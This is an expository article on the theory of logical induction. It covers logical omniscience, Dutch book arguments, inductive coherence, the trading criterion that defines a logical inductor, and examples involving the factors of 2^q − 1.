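# Logical induction and the guarantee that inconsistencies are eventually detected

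## Why limited reasoners hold inconsistent beliefs about logic

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to statements of logic and mathematics, and improve them by thinking for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the theory. A reasoner that meets the paper's standard, called a logical inductor, revises its probabilities day by day so that no betting strategy requiring only modest computation can win unlimited money from it at limited risk. Any inconsistency in the probabilities that such a strategy could exploit for profit therefore eventually disappears. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when this will happen, and much of the later debate about its value concerns this limitation.

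The theory deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) illustrates it with the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The definition of π fixes this digit, so anyone who knows the definition already has all the information needed to determine it. But nobody has worked it out, so the natural response is to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10.

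Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's program can still be unsure of its output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, and thinking can't reveal how the coin landed. But if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, a person may be unsure of the output only because they haven't had time to calculate it, and thinking alone can resolve that uncertainty. Mathematicians face logical uncertainty all the time. When Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, the result seemed to make the twin prime conjecture more likely, but there was no accepted rule for calculating how much more.

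### Why the laws of probability require certainty about every theorem

A formal theory consists of a precise symbolic language and a list of axioms, the sentences it starts from. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a finite chain of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. A contradiction is a sentence that asserts both a statement and its negation. A theory is inconsistent if it proves a contradiction, which makes it worthless because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

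Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, and whenever a program halts with some output, the step-by-step record of the run gives a proof that it does. So Peano arithmetic proves exactly one of the ten sentences "the 87,653rd digit of π is 0", "... is 1" and so on up to 9, and refutes the other nine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out three laws of probability. No probability is negative, every logical truth has probability 1, and if A and B are logically incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B). If instead A implies B, then A is incompatible with "not B", so the probability of "A or not B" is P(A) + P(not B), which cannot exceed 1. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B).

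This harmless-looking inequality causes the trouble. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be the true sentence about the 87,653rd digit, whichever one that is. B is a theorem, so it follows from A, as it follows from anything else. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. (Strictly speaking, the axioms of arithmetic are not truths of logic, but a reasoner who is certain of the axioms ends up in the same place.)

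Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the requirement that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability, given all the logical relations between sentences. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, judges this very unrealistic for any rational scientist, given how much the languages of science can express. Probabilities that violate the requirement are called incoherent. A person who spreads belief evenly over the ten possible values of a mathematically determined digit is therefore incoherent, while someone who guessed the right value and felt certain of it for no reason would meet the requirement on this point. This suggests that coherence is not a measure of good reasoning.

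### The Dutch book argument and the well-informed bookie

The best-known defence of the laws of probability, the Dutch book argument, makes the problem more serious. It goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each of which a person accepts as fair, that together lose the person money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives 60% to "the digit is even" and 60% to "the digit is odd", and treats each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. They would pay $1.20 for the two tickets and exactly one would pay out, so they would lose 20 cents whatever the digit is. A bookie can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose probabilities break the laws, so according to the argument, a rational person's probabilities must obey them.

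Eells explains that the bookie needs no more knowledge of matters of fact than the victim has, and can detect the incoherence with "only logical and mathematical sophistication". This restriction makes the argument fair, because losing money to a bookie with inside information about a race doesn't make a bettor irrational. But the argument doesn't restrict the bookie's logical knowledge in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with the objection that a bookie can run a Dutch book of de Finetti's kind by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not, so only a reasoner who already knows every logical fact is completely protected. For example, suppose someone sells tickets on each of the ten digits a program might output, at 10 cents apiece, and the correct ticket pays a dollar. The prices add up to a dollar and look sensible, but a bookie who has run the program can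 buy the winning ticket and make a certain profit of 90 cents.

### Attempts to weaken the laws

The problem was familiar well before Eells wrote. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, considers the sentence that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Good finds it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to give this a probability of about 1/10, but concedes that the book's theory, like most others, doesn't allow it. Good therefore proposes changing one axiom so that equivalent propositions must have equal probabilities only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 once somebody has proved it, and people who find a contradiction in their beliefs can say that the beliefs are *now* unreasonable without having to say that they always were. Good had practical uses in mind. Applied mathematicians often assume that a convergent sequence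 has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together, and chess players act on claims they think very likely but have not proved.

Good's amendment permits a probability of 1/10 for the millionth digit, but it equally permits 9/10, because it lifts a constraint until the proof is found and does not replace it with another.

Ian Hacking took a similar approach in his 1967 article "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He restated the laws in terms of what is possible *for the person*, where a sentence is personally possible unless the person knows it to be false. He used "know" in a deliberately narrow sense, so that someone can know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because they have never put the two together. He also revised the Dutch book argument to match, admitting only bookies who know no more than the reasoner about logic or about the world.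 Eells replies that this concedes too much. If the reasoner has not noticed an incoherence, by stipulation the bookie has not noticed it either, so a person counts as rational merely by being unaware of any incoherence. Under these rules, the person who priced "even" and "odd" at 60 cents each is safe from a Dutch book as long as they don't add the two prices together.

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed that a rational person must be certain of every sentence that is true by virtue of the words "and", "or" and "not" alone, but may be ignorant of the rest of logic. Eells objected that this requires too much in some cases and too little in others. Some of the required truths are so long that nobody could recognise them, while "for all x, if x is F then x is F" is obvious to everyone but not required. Eells concluded that either the line between logical facts a rational person must see and those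 they may miss should depend on how complex the facts are, or rationality comes in degrees according to where a person's line falls. Eells did not try to construct the measure of complexity that either idea would need.

Polynomial time is a rough measure of what a limited reasoner can compute. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ + 5n. The exponential 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every polynomial. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more than any existing computer could carry out. Scott Aaronson argued in 2013 that questions of logical uncertainty cannot be answered without computational complexity theory, and *Logical Induction* cites those arguments as one of its inspirations.

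### Coherence as the end point of endless thought

Meanwhile, in a separate line of work, logicians kept the laws of probability but applied them to logical sentences. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, first formalised coherence for probabilities on the sentences of a formal theory. In the version that Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues use in *Inductive Coherence* (2016), every theorem must have probability 1, and whenever the theory proves that two sentences are not both true, the probability that at least one of them is true must be the sum of their probabilities.

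Coherence still allows intermediate probabilities, because a theory such as Peano arithmetic, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes some of its sentences. There are many ways to settle all of these sentences without producing a contradiction, and each gives a completion of the theory. Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment of probabilities is a weighted mixture of such completions. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it is true.

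No computer program can produce a coherent assignment of probabilities for Peano arithmetic. A program can list the theorems, but it cannot decide whether an arbitrary sentence will ever appear on the list. Coherence would therefore take a reasoner forever to reach, and a real reasoner can at most approach it.

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) gave a procedure that approaches coherent probabilities. They are defined by a process that builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and discarding any sentence that contradicts those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting infinite list. These probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent list, so it is eventually drawn and kept. If A is on the list and A implies B, no sentence that rules out B can be added, so B eventually joins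 the list too.

No general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so nobody can carry out the step that throws out inconsistent sentences. Demski's approximation instead searches for contradictions for a limited time. To estimate the probability of A, the program draws sentences until it draws A or its negation, and after each draw it spends t units of time looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence. When the round ends, it records which of the two sentences it drew, raises t by one, and starts again with an empty list. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the chance of missing one shrinks towards zero as t grows, while the share of consistent lists does not shrink. The proportion of rounds that end in A therefore converges to the correct value. This guarantees that inconsistencies within randomly drawn theories are eventually detected,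 but it doesn't limit how long detection takes.

Demski did not offer this as a complete solution to logical omniscience. For example, the probability of a universal claim does not rise to 1 as the reasoner checks every instance of it. Sawin and Demski showed the following year that no program can even approximate an assignment of probabilities in which it does rise to 1, if the assignment must also avoid unfounded certainty and be at least weakly coherent.

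### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

A more serious objection to making the limit the only standard is that it puts no constraint on any particular day. *Logical Induction* gives the example of a program whose output on input 7 is still unknown. The output is 0 according to one sentence and 1 according to another. Both clearly cannot be true, so their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. Yet a reasoner may assign probability 1 to both and correct them only when the program finishes running. If it treats every program this way, each sentence still ends up with the right probability, and the reasoner is coherent in the limit. On any given day, though, its opinions about the computations it has not yet run are worthless, and those are the only computations for which it needed probabilities.

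A reasoner can hold inconsistent beliefs about logic even if it must be certain by day n of every sentence with a proof of length n or less. Until the day number reaches the length of a sentence's shortest proof, the reasoner can believe anything about that sentence.

*Inductive Coherence* closes part of this gap by judging the reasoner on a fresh sentence every day. Call a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... quickly computable if a single program writes them out in order and reaches φₙ within a number of steps polynomial in n. Write Mₙ(φ) for the probability the reasoner gives φ on day n. The reasoner is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

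1. Its probability for a plain contradiction goes to 0.
2. If a sequence is quickly computable and the theory proves that each φₙ implies φₙ₊₁, then Mₙ(φₙ) settles down to some value.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and the theory proves, for every n, that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) goes to 1.

The third condition matters most. Take a function f that is slow to compute, and consider the sentences "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "neither". They are easy to write down for each n, and exactly one is true. Suppose a reasoner gives 100% to both of the first two until it has computed f(n). Whenever that takes longer than n days, its probabilities on day n add up to at least 2, so the total cannot converge to 1. Coherence in the limit allowed this habit, but the third condition rules it out, so the reasoner has to treat the claims as mutually exclusive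 before it knows which is true.

If every φₙ in a quickly computable sequence is a theorem, the third condition, applied to φₙ and two copies of a contradiction, gives Mₙ(φₙ) → 1. This holds even if the shortest proofs grow faster than any exponential, so that the proof of φₙ is far too long for the reasoner to find on day n. A similar subtraction shows that sentences that are provably equivalent, pair by pair, have probabilities that converge to each other. The conditions also imply coherence in the limit, because a sequence that repeats one sentence forever is quickly computable, so the conditions apply to that sentence.

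Garrabrant and colleagues also show that an inductively coherent procedure exists. It modifies Demski's by drawing random programs instead of random sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, also describes this change. The procedure treats a program's output as a list of claims and accepts the list if it fits with what it has already accepted, so one draw can add an infinite pattern of claims. "Quickly" refers only to writing the sentences down. Computing a single probability may take the reasoner exponential time or longer, and the conditions set no deadline for the totals to become correct.

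The three conditions also don't cover every pattern that a fast program could find, as the paper acknowledges. They deal with implication and exclusivity but not frequencies, so they give no evident reason to assign probability 1/10 to a given value of a remote digit of π, the judgment Good wanted to preserve. One could keep adding conditions as new patterns came to mind, but *Logical Induction*, which followed within the year, returned to the bookie instead. Hacking had limited the bookie to what the reasoner knows, whereas Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues limit the bookie to strategies that a program can produce in polynomial time. From that one restriction they derive approximate coherence, probabilities that match the frequencies of unpredictable digits, and most of the other properties that earlier writers had asked for separately.

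## The trading test that defines a logical inductor

In the classical Dutch book argument, a bookie offers the reasoner a single set of bets that guarantees the bookie a profit. Garrabrant and colleagues replace this one-time offer with a market that opens every day, forever. The reasoner posts a price for each sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. Traders, which are computer programs, bet against the prices. A separate program publishes proved sentences, which gradually settle what the shares are worth.

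### Proofs, prices and plausible worlds

The deductive process is the program that publishes proved sentences. On day n it outputs a finite list of sentences, Dₙ, which includes everything on the previous day's list. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. In their standard example, Dₙ consists of all theorems provable in Peano arithmetic in at most n characters. The process is allowed to be very slow, because the reasoner's task is to anticipate its results.

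The price of a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1. It is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, and also the cost in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The paper pictures it as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time. The reasoner's belief on day n is the number it has entered for that day, even if it could work out a better one. Most people already know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, for example, but they have to count the ones if the sum is long.

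Shares need a value even while nobody has proved or refuted the sentence, and plausible worlds determine that value. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if and only if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A sentence that begins "for every" or "there is" counts as an indivisible unit, so a plausible world can make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false until the deductive process publishes the axiom of logic that connects them.

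This loose standard is useful because a program can apply it. For any finite set of sentences, the program can go through all the ways of making them true or false and check each one against the finite list Dₙ. No program can do the same for everything that Peano arithmetic will ever prove. As the lists grow, some worlds stop being plausible and never become plausible again.

### What a trader can do

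For each day, a trader produces a trading strategy, which is a finite list of sentences with a formula for each that gives the number of shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. Traders can sell shares they don't own, but then they owe $1 per share if the sentence is true. The formulas can use any price up to and including that day's. They combine prices and fixed fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and using a restricted form of division that never divides by zero. For example, a formula might take the price of φ on day 6 minus the price of ψ on day 7, or zero if the difference is negative. If those prices are 50 cents and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 shares.

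The paper also describes a trader that bets on basic arithmetic and against Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, a price it treats as too high. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the order costs $2.47. Like every trade, this one has a net value of zero at the market's prices. But in any world where both arithmetic sentences have the correct truth values, the trader gains 53 cents if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 if it is false.

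A trader can also profit by detecting that two prices are incoherent, without determining which sentences are true. One of the paper's strategies compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading an amount equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation costs 45 cents, the trader buys 0.05 of a share of φ and sells 0.05 of a share of the double negation. The two sentences are both true or both false in every plausible world, so the trader gains a quarter of a cent whatever φ means.

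The test includes only efficiently computable traders, which write out their strategy for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n and so have more time each day. A strategy consists of formulas in which the prices are variables, and the market supplies their values. The time limit therefore covers writing the formulas but not calculating the prices, which may take far longer.

### Net worth and exploitation

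Write Tᵢ(φ) for the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, once the actual prices are in the formulas. For a world W, let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if it is false. Each share of φ bought on day i costs Pᵢ(φ) and is worth W(φ), so the trader's net worth in W after day n is

Σ Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where the sum runs over every day i from 1 to n and every sentence φ traded on that day. Call this number Vₙ(W). On any one day, the trader can have a different net worth in each plausible world. The formal definition of exploitation collects all of these values over all days:

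{ Vₙ(W) : n = 1, 2, 3, ... and W is plausible on day n }.

A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound means that there is some fixed sum, perhaps $100, that the trader's losses never exceed on any day, in any world that the proofs published by then leave open. The lack of an upper bound means that for every sum, however large, there is a day on which the trader's gains exceed it in at least one world still open.

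In the first of the paper's two worked examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share of it every day. Let t be the first day on which the sentence appears on the deductive process's list. Before then, some plausible worlds may make the sentence false, and in those worlds the trader has lost everything it has spent, which is never more than t/2 dollars. From day t onwards, every plausible world makes the sentence true, so each share is worth $1 and the trader has gained 50 cents per day since the beginning. If t is 10, the trader's net worth is never below −$4.50, and it is $5 on day 10 and $500 on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its losses are limited while its gains grow without limit.

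The second example uses two sentences, φ and ψ, that Peano arithmetic never settles, although it proves "φ or ψ". A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first there may be plausible worlds in which both sentences are false and the trader has lost its $5. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one set of ten shares is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least $5, and $15 in worlds where both sentences are true. If the trader could repeat the purchase at these prices forever, it would exploit the market without ever owning a share in a provable sentence.

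This is why the definition values holdings by plausible worlds instead of counting money paid out. If traders were paid only for sentences on the published list, the trader in the second example would never receive anything, and the reasoner could keep the two incoherent prices indefinitely.

A trader can exploit the market without ever being certain of its gains. Suppose the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, and the price of φ falls towards zero. A trader with $1 spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, each time spending half of what remains. It never spends more than $1, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. There is always a plausible world in which φ is true and all those shares pay out, so the trader exploits the market even though no proof will ever confirm its gains. A market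 that passes the test must therefore keep the price of such a sentence from converging to zero. This is a stronger requirement than the classical Dutch book argument, which penalises only prices that lose money whatever happens.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies this criterion.

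The criterion is much more lenient than de Finetti's in one respect. Like Eells's well-informed bookie, a trader can win money from a logical inductor by using a single logical fact, because its program can contain the right digit. But the trader exploits the market only if its gains grow without limit. The reasoner can therefore lose a million dollars and still pass the test, provided the price eventually becomes correct.

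### Why possible losses must have a limit

The definition puts a lower bound on a trader's net worth because every market would fail if exploitation required only unlimited gains. Suppose one trader buys a share of a sentence every day and another sells one, and the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. On a day when the price is p dollars, the buyer gains 1 − p in worlds where the sentence is true, and the seller gains p in worlds where it is false. These gains add up to $1 a day, or n dollars after n days, so at least one of the traders has plausible gains that grow without limit, whatever the prices are. But if the price stays near 50 cents, each trader's losses also grow without limit in the worlds where the other gains, so neither satisfies the lower bound and neither exploits the market.

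Garrabrant and colleagues show that the same rule excludes some traders that appear to be doing well. Suppose the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader buys 10 shares at 40 cents and sells them at 60, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000, and so on. It profits on every batch. But the first three batches cost $4, $40 and $400, and before each sale there may be a plausible world in which the shares are worthless. Its net worth in such worlds is −$4, then −$38, then −$378, so its possible losses have no limit and it does not exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share makes 20 cents on each swing and never risks more than 40 cents. This trader does exploit the market, so the swings still violate the criterion.

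### Why trades must vary continuously with prices

Arithmetic can describe the program that computes the market's prices, and it can express sentences that refer to themselves, using a technique due to Gödel. So for each day n there is a sentence χₙ that amounts to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and a share pays $1; otherwise χₙ is false and a share pays nothing.

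Now suppose a trader could use the rule "buy one share if the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sell one". It would make at least 50 cents on every such sentence, whatever price the reasoner set. It would never have more than 50 cents at risk if it waited for the deductive process to settle each sentence before betting on the next. This trader would exploit every computable market over a theory that can describe computations, so no such market could be a logical inductor.

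The definition excludes the rule because the number of shares jumps from +1 to −1 at 50 cents. Traders may use only formulas built from the permitted operations, and the results of all such formulas vary continuously with prices. The closest permitted strategy might buy a full share at 49 cents or less, reduce the amount steadily to nothing at 50 cents, and then increase its sales to a full share at 51 cents. This trader does nothing at exactly 50 cents, so the market is safe from it at that price. In general, if a continuous strategy for a single sentence buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as giving traders only finite precision, since a small enough change in a price barely changes what they do.

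The continuity restriction barely limits traders. A trader can replace an abrupt rule such as "buy one share when the price is below 40 cents" with a ramp, where the amount bought rises from zero to one share as the price falls through an arbitrarily narrow range. Many of the paper's proofs start with a trader that follows an abrupt rule and then replace the rule with such a ramp.

With continuous traders, a logical inductor can handle the self-referential sentences. Its price for χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents as n grows. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, the price converges to 80 cents. A price predictably below 80 cents would make the sentence worth buying, and a price predictably above it would make the sentence worth selling, so the price ends up too close to 80 cents for any efficiently computable trader to profit from guessing which side it is on. The paper compares this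 to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability should fall, and if you become confident that it is false, your probability should rise. You end up so near 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability above or below it. Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

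### What the definition assumes

The deductive process must be computable, so that a program can determine which worlds are plausible on a given day. It can take any amount of time to prove a given sentence. To represent a particular theory, the process must also be complete for it, which means that the worlds it never rules out are exactly the worlds consistent with the theory. Without completeness, bets might never be settled. If the process published nothing, a trader who bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day would face possible losses that grew without limit, so the reasoner could keep the price at 50 cents.

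A complete process exists whenever the theory is recursively axiomatizable, meaning that some program can list its axioms. Another program can then list everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but they follow a few simple patterns, so a program can list them. No complete process exists for the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, because no program can list that set.

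The theory must also be consistent for the results about its logical inductors to apply, because an inconsistent theory eventually leaves no plausible worlds in which to value the shares.

Because of the polynomial limit, a trader on day n cannot run a calculation that takes 2ⁿ steps and then bet on the answer. But the criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, so traders can use any pattern that a fast program can produce, including one that nobody has proved or noticed.

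The test covers an unlimited number of days and depends only on what happens over all of them together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. For example, a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. The criterion therefore places no constraint on the prices on any particular day, including the day someone needs to use them.

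Finally, the definition requires the inductor to be computable but sets no polynomial limit on its running time. For theories that can describe computations, such a limit would make the criterion impossible to satisfy. If a program could calculate the price of χₙ on day n in polynomial time, a trader could run that program before writing its strategy. It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, depending on whether the price was below 50 cents. A fixed order does not vary with prices, so it satisfies the continuity rule, and the trader would make at least 50 cents each time. The reasoner therefore needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand. This significantly qualifies the idea that logical inductors are models of limited reasoners, because the polynomial limit applies only to the traders.

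### Narrower and wider classes of trader

Polynomial time is a convenient choice but not an essential one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, call it "not crucial to the definition". It is convenient partly because polynomial-time programs still run in polynomial time when combined or rescaled. For example, a program that can write the nth sentence of a sequence in polynomial time can also write sentence number 2n or n² in polynomial time. Results about the nth sentence on day n therefore also apply to sentences much further along the sequence.

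The class of traders determines which inconsistencies the reasoner must eventually remove. A market that withstands one class also withstands every smaller class, so narrowing the class can only weaken the guarantee. If the only trader were the one that compares φ with "not not φ", the market could pass the test by giving those two sentences equal prices, however absurd its other prices were. In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues consider admitting only traders that run in linear time, or in time proportional to n². The same method of combining traders still works. The resulting inductors could run faster, but they would be "dumber" and would lose some of the properties that hold with polynomial-time traders.

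If the class is widened to include traders that take exponential time, a market could still withstand them, but the inductor would be even slower. No market over a theory that can describe computations withstands every computable trader, because some computable trader can always calculate that market's prices and place fixed orders on the self-referential sentences. The paper's method also needs a program that lists all the traders in the class, and no program can list exactly the programs that produce a strategy every day without ever getting stuck. With a polynomial time limit, listing the traders is easy because the listing program can cut off any trader that runs over its time and treat it as making no trade.

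The form of the strategies can also change. The paper suggests restricting traders to formulas made of straight-line pieces, or allowing wider classes of functions than the permitted operations can express. Other versions would let a trader specify a range of acceptable trades at a given price, or look up the prices directly and then place its orders. In another version, traders would see only randomly drawn verdicts of "true" or "false" instead of prices, with each sentence coming up true with its assigned probability, and the market would have to avoid exploitation with probability 1.

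The method also works for subjects other than logic. It needs basic claims that can be true or false, a language for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", and a process that publishes facts about them over time. If the basic claims described the pixels of a webcam image, the prices would come to reflect patterns in the video. A single market could also include claims about both the webcam and arithmetic, and its prices would come to reflect patterns in both.

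### The existence theorem

The main theorem of *Logical Induction* shows that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion relative to that process. Every recursively axiomatizable theory therefore has a computable logical inductor. The one constructed in the paper, LIA, gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any day, so each day's prices fit into a finite table.

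The theorem covers every efficiently computable trader, although there are infinitely many. To prove that every logical inductor eventually removes a given kind of inconsistency, it is therefore enough to describe one such trader that would exploit any market in which the inconsistency kept returning.

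## Inconsistencies that are easy to check but hard to find

Many logical relations between sentences take the form of a constraint, a linear equation or inequality that their truth values obey when true counts as 1 and false as 0. If exactly one of three sentences is true, for example, their truth values add up to 1. Suppose the theory proves one such constraint for each day n, and a program can write it down in time polynomial in n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any inconsistency between the constraint and a logical inductor's prices on day n then shrinks to zero as n grows. Comparing the prices with the constraint then takes only simple arithmetic, and the proof that the constraint holds can be any length. "Polynomially checkable" is a natural shorthand for these inconsistencies, but it is ambiguous because "checking" can mean writing down the constraint, comparing the prices with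 it, or proving that it holds.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory can't prove this in general. For each n, running the program to the end gives a proof in the theory of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2". That run might take longer than the age of the universe, but the sentence takes only moments to write. A trader can buy the sentence whenever its price is too low and wait for the deductive process to publish it. Because the trader never has to find the proof, the price on day n converges to 1 even if the proof would take far longer than n days to find.

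The theorem also requires that the absolute values of a constraint's coefficients, the numbers that multiply the truth values, sum to no more than some fixed bound. "Exactly one of these four sentences is true" meets this condition because it is the same size every day. If the constraint instead covers n sentences, it exceeds any fixed bound as n grows, even though a program can still write it and compare it with the prices quickly. If the n prices add up to $2, a trader can sell one share of each sentence, but it may owe n dollars in some plausible world until the deductive process shows that the sentences exclude one another. Dividing the constraint by n brings it within the bound, but the theorem then guarantees only that the error in the total becomes small compared with n.

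The guarantee covers less than the shorthand suggests when a false sentence has a short refutation that no fast program can find.

### The last digit of a hidden factor

Let q be the nth prime number, and let d be the last digit of the smallest prime factor of 2^q − 1. For q = 11, the number is 2,047 = 23 × 89, so d is 3. For q = 23, it is 8,388,607 = 47 × 178,481, so d is 7. If 2^q − 1 is prime, it is its own smallest prime factor. For example, q = 5 gives 31, so d is 1. For q = 179, the smallest prime factor is 359, so d is 9.

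When q is odd, the smallest prime factor of 2^q − 1 must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. An odd power of 2 ends in 2 or 8, so 2^q − 1 ends in 1 or 7 and is not divisible by 2 or 5. All other primes end in one of those four digits. For each n, a program can easily write the four sentences of the form "the smallest prime factor of 2^q − 1 ends in d", one for each digit, and exactly one of them is true. The sum of their prices on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, even if nobody has factored the numbers.

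Suppose the prices are 20, 30, 30 and 20 cents, and the true ending is 3. The total is right, but the prices are still incoherent, because coherence would require $1 for the ending 3 and nothing for the rest. Anyone with the full factorisation could show this quickly. They would multiply the factors together, run a fast primality test on each, and read off the last digit of the smallest. (A single prime factor might not be enough, since there could be a smaller one.)

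Factorisations of these numbers can be much harder to find than to verify. According to the encyclopedia MathWorld, Lucas proved in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is composite, meaning that it has smaller factors, without finding any of them. In 1903, Cole showed the American Mathematical Society a factorisation by working out 2^67 − 1 and 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and getting the same number. So the ending for q = 67 is 1. PrimePages' *1277* (2024) lists 2^1277 − 1 as the smallest composite number of this form with no known prime factor. That number has 385 digits, and 1277 is only the 206th prime.

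Once n is large, a logical inductor's prices on day n are still close to right about whether 2^q − 1 is prime, and about the ending if it is, because the modern version of Lucas's test runs in polynomial time. Traders can also try every possible factor up to, say, n³. Whenever this finds the smallest prime factor, the price of the true ending on day n must be close to $1 once n is large. The difficult cases are composite numbers whose prime factors are all large.

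A trader could solve those cases too if it had a polynomial-time factoring method. Such a method runs in time polynomial in the number of digits, and the number of digits here grows only slightly faster than n, so the method would fit within a trader's limit on day n. Mathematicians know of no such method for ordinary computers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains that Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time but needs a quantum computer that nobody has yet built.

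Factoring on ordinary computers advanced rapidly in the autumn of 2026. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, proved that a program can find the smallest prime factor of any number N in a number of steps that eventually falls below any fixed positive power of N, however small. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*, reports that a month later an AI system at Google proved a better bound, in which the time grows roughly exponentially with the cube root of the number of digits, still faster than any polynomial. According to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026), Scott Aaronson rejected later rumours that an AI company had a practical polynomial-time method.

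If a polynomial-time factoring method exists, every logical inductor eventually prices the endings correctly on day n, even if nobody discovers the method. If no such method exists, a false ending may keep a substantial price on day n for arbitrarily large n.

The price therefore depends on how hard it is to pick out the true sentence, not on the length of its proof. The sentence that correctly states a factor's ending may sell for 30 cents even though it has a short proof, because no known program can quickly tell which of the four sentences is true.

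### Why coherence is hard to check

The difficulty extends well beyond factoring. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) studied the general problem of deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent, given only the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". They took the problem from Nils Nilsson, who asked whether "if A then B" can have probability 0.6 when A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3. It can't, because the probability that A is true and B is false is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the conditional sentence has probability at most 0.5.

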